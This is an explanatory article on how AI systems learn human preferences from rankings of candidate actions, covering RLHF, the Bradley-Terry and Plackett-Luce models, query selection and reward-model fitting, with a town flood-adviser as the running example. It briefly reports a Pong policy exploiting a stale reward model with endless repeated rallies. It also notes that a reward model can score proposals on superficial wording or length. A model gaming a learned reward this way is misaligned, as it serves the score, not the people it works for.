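# Learning human preferences from rankings of candidate actions, and the limits of the method

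## How ranking proposed actions reveals preferences

An artificial intelligence system can learn what a person wants without that person writing it down. The system proposes several actions, the person ranks them from best to worst, and a statistical model learns to predict such rankings. Once the model predicts well, the system can use it to judge actions that nobody has ranked. Researchers first used this procedure on simulated robots and game-playing programs, and chatbot developers later adopted it. When the system is then trained to score well on the learned model, the procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

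Suppose a town on a river floods every few years, and its council has bought an AI adviser. The adviser proposes four measures: raising the levee, widening the river channel, buying out the homes on the lowest ground, and installing an early-warning system. A council member ranks the levee first, then the warning system, then the channel, and the buyouts last.

Each of the four measures is a *candidate action*, a term that covers anything from a single move in a game or a written answer to a whole plan. The set of four that the adviser presents to the council member is a *query*, and she is the *evaluator*. Her ranking is evidence about her *utilities*, which are numbers that represent how much she values each option, with higher numbers for options she prefers. Nobody can observe these numbers directly, so the adviser fits a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts the utility her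 rankings imply for an action. After enough queries, the reward model should predict reasonable utilities for proposals she has never seen.

The adviser still has to use the scores to choose actions. An AI's *policy* is the rule or trained model it uses to make that choice. A simple policy scores every available proposal and takes the top one. RLHF adjusts the policy itself, by trial and error, until its actions score well. The adjusted policy then produces new proposals, the evaluator ranks some of them, and the process repeats. A related design, the approval-directed agent, takes whatever action it expects its overseer would rate highest after thinking it over.

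The council member's ranking also depends on her *world model*, meaning her beliefs about how things are and what an action will lead to. An AI has a world model too. She puts the levee first because she believes higher walls will keep the water out, and because she wants houses to stay dry and neighbours to stay put. The adviser sees only the ranking, which doesn't separate her beliefs from what she cares about.

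### Why ask for a ranking

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the goal as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The formula would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough one may well produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what anyone wanted.

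Demonstration avoids the formula, but it needs a person who can do the task well. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) lists reasons why people's demonstrations to robots usually fall short: remote control is awkward, the robot may have many joints to steer at once, and people have cognitive limits. Judging takes less skill. The council member could not design a levee, but she can read four proposals and say which she would vote for. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the evaluator to a sports coach, who cannot perform at the athlete's level but whose comments still help. Lambert's 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* makes the same claim for text, that a person who could not yet write a good answer can often pick the stronger of two.

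This advantage has limits even in ordinary work. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, points out that a person may find two versions of a computer program too demanding to compare, because reading the code takes time and running it takes effort.

Why not ask for marks out of ten? One council member's seven is another's five, and the same member may mark more harshly after a long budget meeting. A ranking throws away the marks and keeps the order, which survives any shifting or stretching of a person's private scale. The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out part of the reason almost a century ago. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that an observer who judges the same pair of items on different occasions does not always give the same answer. In a generous mood, though, a person sees more merit than usual in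 both of two handwriting samples, and so the generosity tends to drop out of the comparison. His law reads:

S1 − S2 = x12 × √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2)

S1 and S2 are the positions of the two items on a psychological scale. The term x12 is the share of occasions on which the observer prefers item 1, converted into a distance on the normal curve. The two σ terms measure how much the observer's impression of each item fluctuates, and r is the correlation between the fluctuations. If both σ terms equal 1, the difference between the impressions has a standard deviation of about 1.41 when they fluctuate independently (r = 0), but only about 0.63 when a shared mood moves them together (r = 0.8). Comparing the items on the same occasion is then much less noisy than comparing scores given on separate days.

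The cancelling of moods is a real effect, but its size is uncertain. Thurstone did not think comparisons always gained from it. One fine sample can also make its neighbour look worse, which lowers r, and for complicated items such as handwriting he thought it safe to take r as zero.

The modern evidence also supports rankings less clearly than the usual argument suggests. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Their controlled test instead examined whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or from exact reward totals when a program supplies both. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely, but neither was consistently better in Atari video games. Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairwise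 rankings anyway and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

However, a comparison carries only a small amount of information, as Bıyık notes, while a demonstration shows a choice at every step. A choice between two options provides at most one bit, and a complete ranking of the town's four measures provides less than five bits.

### A rule for choices that waver

Because people waver, a reward model cannot treat each ranking as proof that one utility exceeds another. It needs a rule that links utilities to the chance of a choice. The standard rule for pairs is the Bradley-Terry model:

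P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

Here uA and uB are the evaluator's utilities for A and B. If the utilities are equal, the evaluator is equally likely to prefer either action. If the council member's utility for the levee is 1 higher than her utility for the warning system, she will prefer the levee about 73% of the time.

The rule uses only the differences between utilities. Adding ten to all four of her utilities would not change the predictions, so her rankings cannot show whether she likes all the measures or merely dislikes some less than others.

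Fitting a reward model means using the rule in reverse, to infer utilities from observed choices. If she orders two actions the same way every time, their utilities are probably far apart, and if she keeps changing her mind, they are close together. The adviser can therefore learn something about the strength of her preferences from how consistently she chooses, which a single ranking could not show. The Plackett-Luce model extends the rule to complete rankings by treating each one as a series of first choices from the options that remain.

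### From handwriting samples to language models

Thurstone wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of children's drawings or people's opinions on disputed public issues, and he based his scale on the normal curve. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the logistic rule now named after them. Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s as a way to rate players in tournaments. The Elo system used in chess is closely related, and it uses the gap between two players' ratings to predict the chance that one beats the other.

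In all this work somebody else supplied the items, and the aim was to measure them. In AI, a learning system could produce the items itself and then improve on them. From 2011 several groups applied the idea to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. They replaced the given reward with one that the system inferred from people's preferences. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by robot swarms, where the designer knows what the swarm should do but not what reward would make a single robot contribute. The robot shows a behaviour, an expert ranks it against the best one so far, and the robot updates its estimate of the expert's preferences and picks a new behaviour to show. On two small test problems, the "mountain car" and a model of cancer treatment, a couple of dozen rankings were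 enough to learn a competent policy.

Five years later Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, applied the loop to deep neural networks. They ran three processes in parallel. In the first, the policy acted in a simulated environment and learned to increase its predicted reward. In the second, the system took pairs of clips from that behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and showed them to a person, who chose the better clip, marked them as equal or declined to compare them. In the third, the reward model was updated to fit all the answers so far, using the pairwise rule given above, with a clip's utility equal to the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps. The team also included a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make mistakes when the difference between two clips is obvious.

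The method used little human feedback. Contractors read one or two sentences about the task, then spent three to five seconds on each answer, so each task took between half an hour and five hours of a person's time. With 700 answers per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks.

Results were less even on seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers for each. In the driving game Enduro, the evaluators rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the policy did better than one trained on the game's own score. In Qbert, the policy trained on human feedback didn't get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. The most convincing example was a task with no obvious formula for reward, in which a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, which took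 evaluators less than an hour to give.

These figures warrant caution because each result with real human feedback comes from a single run. The researchers, who knew the algorithm, also supplied the feedback themselves for two of the robotics tasks and for the backflips.

The evaluator also has to keep ranking as the system's behaviour changes. In one variant, the team collected all the answers at the beginning of training, and the policy later behaved in ways that the reward model could not score reliably. On Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence.

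With language models, the candidate actions became written answers. Evaluators for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that Shi describes as the foundation of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. The developers then trained on every pair within each ranking, which gives 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine.

### Human rankings in 2026

Training now uses other signals alongside human rankings. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer against a known solution, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes these as the usual subjects for automatically checked rewards. Such a check shows whether an answer is correct, but not how much to reward style, consistency or length, and it can't be used for a condolence letter or a town's flood policy, which have no known solution.

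For open-ended work, the main alternative is a written rubric, a list of explicit criteria. A language model marks an answer against each criterion, and the marks are combined into one reward. *JudgmentBench* (2026) treats rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists, and cites work in which training on rubrics improved instruction following more than training on preference-based reward models. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites developers' recent technical reports as a sign that rubrics also matter in large-scale training. It criticizes preference-based reward models because they need preference data and can be opaque. But rubrics depend heavily on the model that does the marking, and they don't always remove the need for rankings, since some of the methods that *JudgmentBench* surveys learn their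 rubrics from preference data.

A language model can also do the ranking in place of a human evaluator. Manning, the publisher of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, says that AI feedback approximates human preference labels at a fraction of the cost, while human labels are noisy but have little bias. Machine-written text has largely replaced human writing in the example answers that developers use to teach a model to follow instructions. Lambert calls the picture mixed for preference data, although academic studies find that AI labels perform about as well as human ones.

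Outsiders cannot tell how much of a leading model's training still comes from people. Lambert calls collecting and processing this data the most opaque part of the training process, and very few open models are released with all their human preference data. Human feedback is still a large business. Lambert says a typical contract for human data is worth about $500,000. He also reports that Arena, a company built on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, reached annualised revenue of roughly $100 million in 2026, though it sells evaluation rather than training data.

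### What the ranking has to reflect

The method assumes that a ranking reflects what the evaluator values, but some critics doubt that there is a stable quantity to reflect. Economists justify using a single utility number with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem requires preferences to obey certain axioms, including that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert holds that essentially none of the axioms are true in RLHF, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and have many dimensions. That seems too strong as a verdict on the method, which has still trained useful policies. The pairwise rule allows for people wavering, and random wavering averages out with more answers.

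Consistent errors do not average out. Suppose the council member ranks the levee first because she believes it will protect the whole valley, but it will actually push the floodwater onto farms downstream, an outcome she would hate. She will give the same ranking every time. The pairwise rule has no term for mistaken beliefs, so the reward model will represent her consistent ranking as a strong preference for levees.

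Her ranking shows what she values only if she can work out what each proposal involves, correctly predict its effects, and understand it in concepts she already has. These conditions seem easy to meet when she is ranking four short proposals about a river she has lived beside. They are harder to meet if the adviser gives her a four-hundred-page drainage plan, or a measure unlike anything she has a word for. She would probably still produce a ranking, but it might not show what she values.

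## Choosing the candidate actions and asking for the ranking

The council member ranks only what the adviser shows her. The adviser's designer has already chosen what kind of thing she will rank, how the system produces candidates, how it picks a few for each query, and what form her answer takes. A poor choice on any of these can waste her time or hide a strong preference.

### What the evaluator ranks

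The smallest candidate action is a single step. For example, an adviser that controls a town's sluice gates might ask an evaluator whether to open the upper gate now or in an hour. The question takes a few seconds to read, but the right answer depends on how much more rain falls and what the adviser does with the other gates afterwards. The evaluator has to predict both herself before she can rank the two steps.

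A short clip, like those Christiano and colleagues used, shows the evaluator part of what follows from an action. A longer clip would show more, but it takes longer to watch and still yields only one answer. Some clips show nothing worth judging. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a clip in which the robot barely moves, which provides little information for training the reward model and makes wrong answers more likely.

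People can be unsure what to look at even when the clips are clear. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019), 15 people trained a real robot arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. One participant had trouble working out what they were being asked to compare, and wanted the system to label the movement that avoided the collision better. This would save effort, but the system would also be telling the evaluator which difference ought to matter.

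The town's four flood measures are whole plans, so the council member can weigh the price of a levee against the safety it provides. She could not do that from a clip of an excavator. But she has to read each plan and remember it while she reads the others, and each plan's rank reflects everything in it. If she ranks the buyouts last, the adviser cannot tell whether she objects to the cost, the demolition or the date. It has to offer her buyouts with different costs and dates to find out.

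The adviser could also describe outcomes without the measures that produce them, such as one in which the river reaches Mill Lane once in fifty years and twelve families move away. The council member then doesn't have to predict what each measure would do, so her ranking depends more directly on what she values. The adviser has to make those predictions instead, and if they are wrong, it may choose a bad measure even though it has learned her values correctly.

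### Where the candidates come from

The easiest candidates to produce are samples from the current policy. A language model can answer the same prompt several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and a robot can take clips from its recent experience. These are also the behaviours it is most important for the reward model to score. But if the policy has a fixed habit, all the candidates will share it. If the adviser only proposes concrete walls, the council member can rank the walls but can't show that she would prefer a wetland.

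A little algebra shows what goes missing. Many robot studies assume that a person's utility for an action is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as speed or distance from an obstacle. For flood measures with two features, the difference between the utilities of A and B is then:

uA − uB = w1 × (cost of A − cost of B) + w2 × (families moved by A − families moved by B)

The weights w1 and w2 measure how much the council member cares about each feature, and the adviser has to infer them from her answers. If every candidate moves the same number of families, the second bracket is always zero, and the adviser cannot learn w2 from any number of rankings. The reward model will still score a plan that moves fifty families, but the part of the score that depends on the number of families moved will come from the adviser's starting assumptions. More generally, a reward model can use rankings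 to score new actions only on features that varied among the ranked actions.

Designers can therefore vary the candidates on purpose. *JudgmentBench*, which tested how lawyers judge machine-written legal documents, used one language model to write every document at three levels of quality. The instructions asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six aspects, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. This is a sensible way to vary quality, but all six aspects rise and fall together, so a lawyer's preference for the better document could not show which of them she cared about. To learn the weight of each aspect, a designer has to vary them separately.

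A robot may not produce varied behavior on its own. In the *SENIOR* method, the robot earns extra reward for visiting positions that are common in the clips people preferred but rare in its own experience. The method then picks pairs of clips that show plenty of movement in clearly different directions. On six simulated tasks, such as opening a door or a window, the stronger version of the method reached an average success rate of 97%, against 70% for the best of five other methods. Ni and colleagues intended the pairs to be easy for people to compare, but the simulations could not test this because a program with access to the true reward gave all the answers. The improvement must have come from more useful clips and better exploration.

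A third option is to search for the set of behaviours whose ranking would teach the system most. The search can be slow. In the study with the real robot arm, each query took about 45 seconds to generate, and several participants complained about the wait. The search can also stop at a pair that scores well but teaches little, because the best pair is hard to find among so many possible movements.

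Palan and colleagues dealt with that second problem by keeping a reasonable candidate in every query. The evaluator first demonstrates the task by steering the robot herself. She then ranks her demonstration and two computed behaviours, and the top-ranked one stays for the next round, much as *APRIL* compared the robot's new behaviour with its best so far. The team tested this with simulated evaluators in a driving simulator and a lunar-landing game. When the demonstration was poor, the robot learned as much from ten of these queries as from about 20 ordinary ones in the landing game and far more than 25 in the driving simulator. The benefit was smaller when the demonstration was already good, because anything better would have looked much like it, and the search favours behaviours that differ from each other.

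### Which query to ask next

Once the adviser has generated candidates, it must decide which few to show the evaluator. Choosing at random works but wastes questions, because the adviser can often predict the answer. *Active query selection* means choosing the question from which the adviser expects to learn the most, given what the evaluator has said so far.

Suppose the adviser has two equally likely hypotheses about the council member, that she mainly wants to keep houses dry or that she mainly wants to leave the river as it is. If the adviser asks her to compare a warning system that works with one that often fails, both hypotheses predict with the same confidence that she will choose the working system. Either answer leaves the hypotheses equally likely, so the query yields 0 bits of information about which is correct.

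The adviser could instead ask her to compare the levee with the warning system. Under the first hypothesis, there is a 90% chance that she will choose the levee. Under the second, there is a 90% chance that she will choose the warning system, which leaves the river alone. If she chooses the levee, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 90%. Uncertainty falls from 1 bit for two equally likely hypotheses to about 0.47 bits for a 90–10 split, so the query yields about 0.53 bits. By symmetry, it yields the same if she chooses the warning system.

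This quantity is the *information gain*, and an adviser that uses it asks the query with the largest expected gain. An older and popular rule, *volume removal*, starts by giving each hypothesis a weight, here 0.5 and 0.5. After an answer, the adviser multiplies each weight by the probability of that answer under that hypothesis. If the council member chooses the levee, the weights become 0.45 and 0.05. Their total has fallen from 1 to 0.5, so the answer has removed half of the volume. The rule picks the query that should remove the most volume.

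In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a serious flaw in this rule. Suppose the adviser asks the council member to choose between the levee and an identical levee. Both hypotheses give each answer a probability of 50%, so each weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Half the volume is removed again, although her answer has told the adviser nothing. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a query made of identical options always achieves the highest possible score under volume removal. In practice the rule has worked because search algorithms usually fail to find such a query and return another.

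Even when the options are not identical, volume removal tends to produce pairs that people can hardly tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues describe a household robot that must learn how fast to reach for a plate and treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. To rule out half of the range with one answer, it asks the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. The answer would be very useful if the user could feel the difference, but a real person would guess, and the robot would discard half of the range based on that guess.

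Information gain avoids this problem, provided the adviser has a realistic model of how people choose. The same quantity can be written as a difference between two uncertainties:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the adviser knew her preferences

For the levee and the warning system, the first term is 1 bit, because the adviser cannot predict which she will choose. The second is 0.47 bits, because she would still answer against her usual preference one time in ten. For the two identical levees, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. The rule favours questions that the adviser cannot answer but the evaluator can. The team's simulated robot learned faster with this rule than with volume removal, and participants who trained a real robot reported that this rule's questions were easier.

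In the formula, however, "easy" only means that the options differ a lot in utility. A choice between two four-hundred-page drainage plans would count as easy if one were much better, even though the council member would need a week to find out which. The team's framework can partly account for this by subtracting a penalty from each query's information gain, based on the time it takes or how difficult the options are to interpret, but someone still has to estimate that penalty.

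Bıyık and colleagues also prove that the adviser should stop as soon as even the best available question would yield too little information to justify the burden of answering it. Suppose the council member has just chosen the levee, which raised the probability of the first hypothesis to 90%. Another question with the same 90% predictions would now yield only 0.21 bits. If her answer fits the first hypothesis again, a third such question would yield 0.03 bits. An adviser that values her time at 0.1 bits per question would ask the second and skip the third.

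All of these rules choose one query at a time, because finding the best sequence of queries is computationally intractable. In theory, ignoring sampling errors, this approach is guaranteed to gain at least 95% of the information from the best sequence if it uses about three times as many queries.

The evaluator can waste time waiting for a new computation after each answer, so a designer may prefer to generate queries in batches. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, warn against just taking the highest-scoring queries, which are often nearly the same question. One remedy is to start with a larger set of good queries, find the two most alike, drop the less informative one, and repeat until the batch is small enough. They also describe rules for choosing queries when the designer only wants to find the best action. The queries then don't need to establish how the council member ranks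 two measures she would never choose.

### The form of the answer

The designer also has to decide how the council member answers a query. The member could choose between two measures, pick the best of several, rank them all, sort them into groups or give each a score. A simple way to compare these formats is to count the possible answers, because the base-2 logarithm of that number is the most bits of information an answer can carry.

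| Format | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two | 2 | 1 bit |
| Choose between two, or call them equal | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Pick the best of four | 4 | 2 bits |
| Sort four into a better two and a worse two | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| Rank all four | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| Score each of four from 1 to 5 | 625 | 9.3 bits |

These are upper limits, which an answer reaches only if every possible answer is equally likely and the evaluator is perfectly consistent. By this measure, ranking is better than picking, and scoring is better than both. The experiments support ranking over picking more strongly than they support scoring over both.

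Palan and colleagues compared ranking with picking in their driving simulator and landing game. With three or five options per query, a system approached the true utilities faster when it learned from full rankings than when it learned only the top choice. Ranking three options did as well as picking the best of five. This is consistent with the number of possible answers, since three options can be ranked in six ways, which gives at most 2.6 bits, while a pick from five gives at most 2.3. A program answered every query in this comparison. The study with 15 people used only pairs, for which ranking and picking are the same.

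Ranking also takes longer. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed online participants as they judged whether words have positive or negative associations. Labelling one word took about 4.4 seconds. Picking the most positive of four words and labelling it took 6.5 seconds. Ranking four words and marking where the positive ones ended took 17.3 seconds.

The researchers then simulated the learning, with answers generated from existing ratings of the words. To reach 75% accuracy, their system needed 1,310 labels, 468 picks or 191 rankings. Multiplying these numbers by the response times gives about 95 minutes of labelling, 51 minutes of picking or 55 minutes of ranking. Picking and ranking both took much less time than labelling, but ranking four words was no faster than picking one. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues predicted that larger rankings would do better, and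 that ranking ten words would be most efficient with their interface. Picking was most efficient with three words.

Actively selecting the words helped in every format. It cut the number of rankings needed from 315 to 196 in one set of runs, and the number of picks from roughly 700 to 500.

Single words take almost no time to read, so these timings may not apply to flood plans. Once the council member has spent an hour reading four plans, putting them in order probably adds little work, which would favour a full ranking. But she may know her favourite and order the rest carelessly. Neither simulated comparison allows for that, because the evaluators follow the same rule all the way down the list. If real people take less care over third place than first, full rankings will help less than they did in the simulations.

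If the council member sorts ten plans into two groups of five and says that every plan in one group is better than every plan in the other, that one judgment implies 25 pairwise preferences. But all 25 rest on the same overall impression, and a poor plan in the better group is rated too highly because of the other plans in it. An adviser that treated them as 25 independent answers would become far too confident about her preferences.

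Studies that had people both score and compare mostly favour comparisons, although scores look best in the table. *JudgmentBench* has the most detailed evidence from professionals. It recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience and gave them 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a client email or analysing a court order. On some tasks, lawyers scored three documents against a detailed rubric that legal experts had written. On others, they compared three documents in pairs. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, and the median rubric score took 4.73 minutes.

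The comparisons were also more accurate. The lawyers chose the document that the language model had written to the higher standard in 66.9% of comparisons. When they used rubrics, that document came out ahead 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. Pooling the judgments on each task widened the gap. The average correlation with the intended order of quality was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. The rubrics often missed the difference in quality because about three-quarters of their criteria gave the same points to documents of different quality.

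The better documents were usually longer, so some of the lawyers' accuracy may have come from favouring length for its own sake. The researchers collected 300 further comparisons after regenerating the weaker document to reverse which of the two was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. If that share held for all the comparisons, about 6 of the 17 percentage points above chance would remain, not much more than the rubrics' 4. This adjustment is probably too harsh, since a thorough legal analysis is often longer for good reason, and length may have raised the rubric scores too. The saving in time is better supported than the gain in accuracy, although lawyers who simply favoured the longer document would also have decided quickly.

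Experts judging paintings also agreed more when they compared them than when they rated them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three genres. Every expert both rated the paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs, on brushwork, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. On a scale where 1 means that all experts produce the same order, agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made 612 comparisons for every 50 ratings, which would favour comparisons, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the numbers. In a much smaller study of image captions with eight raters, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that comparisons produced more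 agreement than ratings and were also faster.

Agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, because experts may agree on a shortcut such as length. Comparisons show only differences in utility, so Zhao and colleagues used them to order the paintings and then used the ratings on which experts agreed most closely to set the scale. The town's adviser could add one question asking whether the council member finds any of the four measures acceptable.

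The last choice is whether to let the council member avoid picking a plan. The experts who compared paintings could declare a tie, and *APReL* reports that an "About Equal" button can make learning more efficient. A tie is useful evidence that two utilities are close. "I cannot tell" is different, since she may say it about two plans that differ enormously but that she doesn't understand. Some systems treat the two answers as the same. In *SENIOR*, a pair that the evaluator marks as incomparable enters the training data as a half-and-half preference, which pushes the reward model to give both clips the same utility. Christiano and colleagues kept the two answers separate. Removing both buttons would be worse, since it forces people to choose between options they cannot distinguish.

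### How the shortlist steers the answer

Even with the best format, the council member can answer honestly and still end up with a measure she doesn't want, because of what the adviser left out. Suppose her utilities are 3 for the levee, 2 for the warning system, 1 for the channel and 0 for the buyouts, and that her choices vary as the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models predict. If the adviser offers all four, she picks the levee 64% of the time. If it offers only the levee and the buyouts, she picks the levee 95% of the time. If it offers only the warning system and the buyouts, she picks the warning system 88% of the time, and her choice doesn't show that her favourite, the levee, was missing.

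Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) analyse this situation mathematically in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*. In their model, an algorithm ranks all the options by its own preferences and shows the top few to a person, who picks one but sometimes misjudges what she wants. They prove that she often does better with an algorithm whose preferences differ from hers than with one that shares them exactly.

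In one example, a driver called Alice has three routes to choose from. On her own, she takes the best route 90% of the time and mistakes the second-best for it the other 10%. A navigation app wrongly ranks the worst route above the second-best, so it shows her only the best and the worst. She never confuses those two, so the app's mistake leads her to take the best route every time.

If an algorithm mistakenly moves the person's favourite down its list, she is always worse off, because the favourite is less likely to reach her and every other option becomes more likely to win. Swapping the two options she values least always helps her. For options in between, the effect depends on how reliably she chooses. A fairly accurate person may gain from a swap that would hurt a very erratic one.

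Song and colleagues identify the best and worst algorithms for the case where only the favourite has any value to the person. The best ranks her favourite first and the rest in the reverse of her own order, while the worst ranks her favourite last and the rest in her order. For the town's four measures, the best adviser would show the levee and the buyouts, and the worst would show the warning system and the channel. Both advisers disagree with the council member on three of the six possible pairs, so counting how often an adviser's preferences match hers would not show which of the two she should avoid.

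This theory is about helping a person choose, which conflicts with the adviser's other aim of learning what she prefers. A shortlist of the levee and the buyouts makes her decision easy, but if the adviser already knows that she likes levees and dislikes buyouts, it learns almost nothing from her answer. It may learn more by asking her to compare the levee with the warning system, but she is also more likely to choose wrongly between those two. The designer can reduce the conflict by keeping learning queries separate from actual decisions, so that her answer to a query doesn't commit the town to building anything.

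A shortlist that suits most council members may omit the only measure that another member would choose. Song and colleagues prove that maximising total benefit never requires a random shortlist. They also show that the shortlist with the highest total benefit can leave a minority worse off than choosing without help, and that in some cases only a less predictable shortlist benefits everyone. If the adviser occasionally includes an unusual measure, members who dislike it can usually tell and skip it, while a member who wants it will probably choose it. Her choice would also give the adviser its first evidence about a kind of measure it had not shown before.

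## Turning rankings into a model of preferences

The council member has ranked the levee first, then the warning system, the channel and the buyouts. To learn from that order, the adviser needs a formula for how likely she was to give it. The adviser can then look for the utilities under which all her rankings so far would have been likely.

### The probability of a ranking

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of first choices. The council member picks her favourite of the four measures, then her favourite of the three that remain, then her favourite of the last two. At each step, the chance that she picks option A is:

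P(pick A) = exp(uA) / (sum of exp(u) over all the options that remain)

When only two options are left, this is the Bradley-Terry rule. Suppose her utilities are 2 for the levee, 1 for the warning system, 0 for the channel and −1 for the buyouts. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 11.48.

| Her choice | Options that remain | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
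| Levee | All four | 7.39 / 11.48 | 0.644 |
| Warning system | Three | 2.72 / 4.09 | 0.665 |
| Channel | Two | 1 / 1.37 | 0.731 |

The buyouts then take last place automatically. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 0.31, so she would rank the measures in order of their utilities less than a third of the time. That order is still the most likely of the 24 possible. She would give the exact reverse about once in 1,300 rankings.

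Zhao and Xia's *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) describes the same model in a way closer to Thurstone's. Each time the council member ranks the measures, her impression of each one is its utility plus random noise, and she sorts the measures by these impressions. Thurstone assumed that the noise follows a normal curve. If it instead follows a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, the result is the Plackett-Luce model. Zhao and Xia note that no other known choice of noise gives a simple formula for the probability of a full ranking. This probably explains much of the model's popularity.

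The formula also assumes that she works from the top down and takes equal care at every step. If she started by crossing out the worst measure, the same utilities would give the 24 orders somewhat different probabilities.

### Fitting the reward model

To fit the reward model, the adviser looks for the utilities that give the highest probability to the rankings it has observed. Multiplying many small probabilities is awkward, so it adds their logarithms instead. The *log-likelihood* of one ranking is:

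log P(ranking) = sum over steps of [u(picked option) − log(sum of exp(u) over the options that remain)]

For the ranking above, this is −0.44 − 0.41 − 0.31 = −1.16. The adviser adds up this quantity over all her rankings and adjusts the utilities to make the total as high as possible, which is called maximum likelihood estimation.

A neural reward model is a network that reads a description of a proposal and outputs one number, rather than storing a separate utility for each measure. For written answers, developers usually start with a trained language model and replace its last layer with one that produces a score.

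If the untrained network gives all four measures a score of 0, every order has a probability of 1 in 24. At each step of the council member's ranking, calculus gives a correction to the score of every remaining option. The correction is upwards for the option she picked, by 1 minus the probability the model gave it, and downwards for each option she passed over, by that option's probability. In the first step, the levee gets +0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. In the second, the warning system gets +0.67 and the last two get −0.33 each. In the third, the channel gets +0.5 and the buyouts get −0.5. The totals are +0.75 for the levee, +0.42 for the warning system, −0.08 for the channel and −1.08 for the buyouts.

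Training changes the network's weights slightly so that the scores move in these directions, then repeats this with the next ranking. The changes get smaller as the predictions improve. Because the same weights score every proposal, a change that raises the levee's score also raises the scores of proposals that the network represents in a similar way. The reward model can therefore score proposals that nobody has ranked, but it may give a high score to one that resembles a levee only in its wording.

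Maximum likelihood can break down when there is little data. If the council member has ranked the levee first every time, raising its utility always makes her rankings more probable, so no finite value is best. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) gives the exact condition for a finite fit. Among options that comparisons connect, directly or through others, a chain of wins must lead from each option to every other one, so the levee has to lose at least once. Developers can keep utilities from growing without limit by stopping the training early or penalising large values.

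### Whole rankings or separate pairs

The adviser could also split her ranking into pairs and fit the Bradley-Terry rule to them. One ranking of four measures gives six pairs, such as levee over warning system and levee over channel. InstructGPT's developers split their rankings this way.

The answers to the six pairwise comparisons depend on one another. If the council member ranks the levee above the warning system and the warning system above the channel, she must also rank the levee above the channel. Six independent answers could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those correspond to a ranking. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as levee over channel, channel over warning system, and warning system over levee. The pairwise fit assigns some probability to these 40 outcomes, even though no ranking can produce them.

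Even so, when utilities are a weighted sum of known features, both methods converge on the true weights as rankings accumulate, at least for features that varied among the ranked actions. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove this in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. For both methods, their bound on the error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rankings, so halving it takes four times as many.

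The whole-ranking fit is *asymptotically more efficient*, meaning that with enough data its estimates scatter less around the true values. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with up to 500 rankings, where the whole-ranking fit had a smaller error with four options per ranking and a larger advantage with nine. However, they generated those rankings from the Plackett-Luce model itself. If a real evaluator takes less care over the lower places, the whole-ranking formula is no longer correct, and the proof does not guarantee its advantage.

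A designer who splits rankings also has to choose carefully which pairs to keep. Zhao and Xia show that, under the Plackett-Luce model, the safe approach is to compare the option in a given position with every option below it and weight those comparisons equally. Keeping all six pairs with equal weight satisfies this rule, but keeping only pairs of neighbours in the ranking breaks it.

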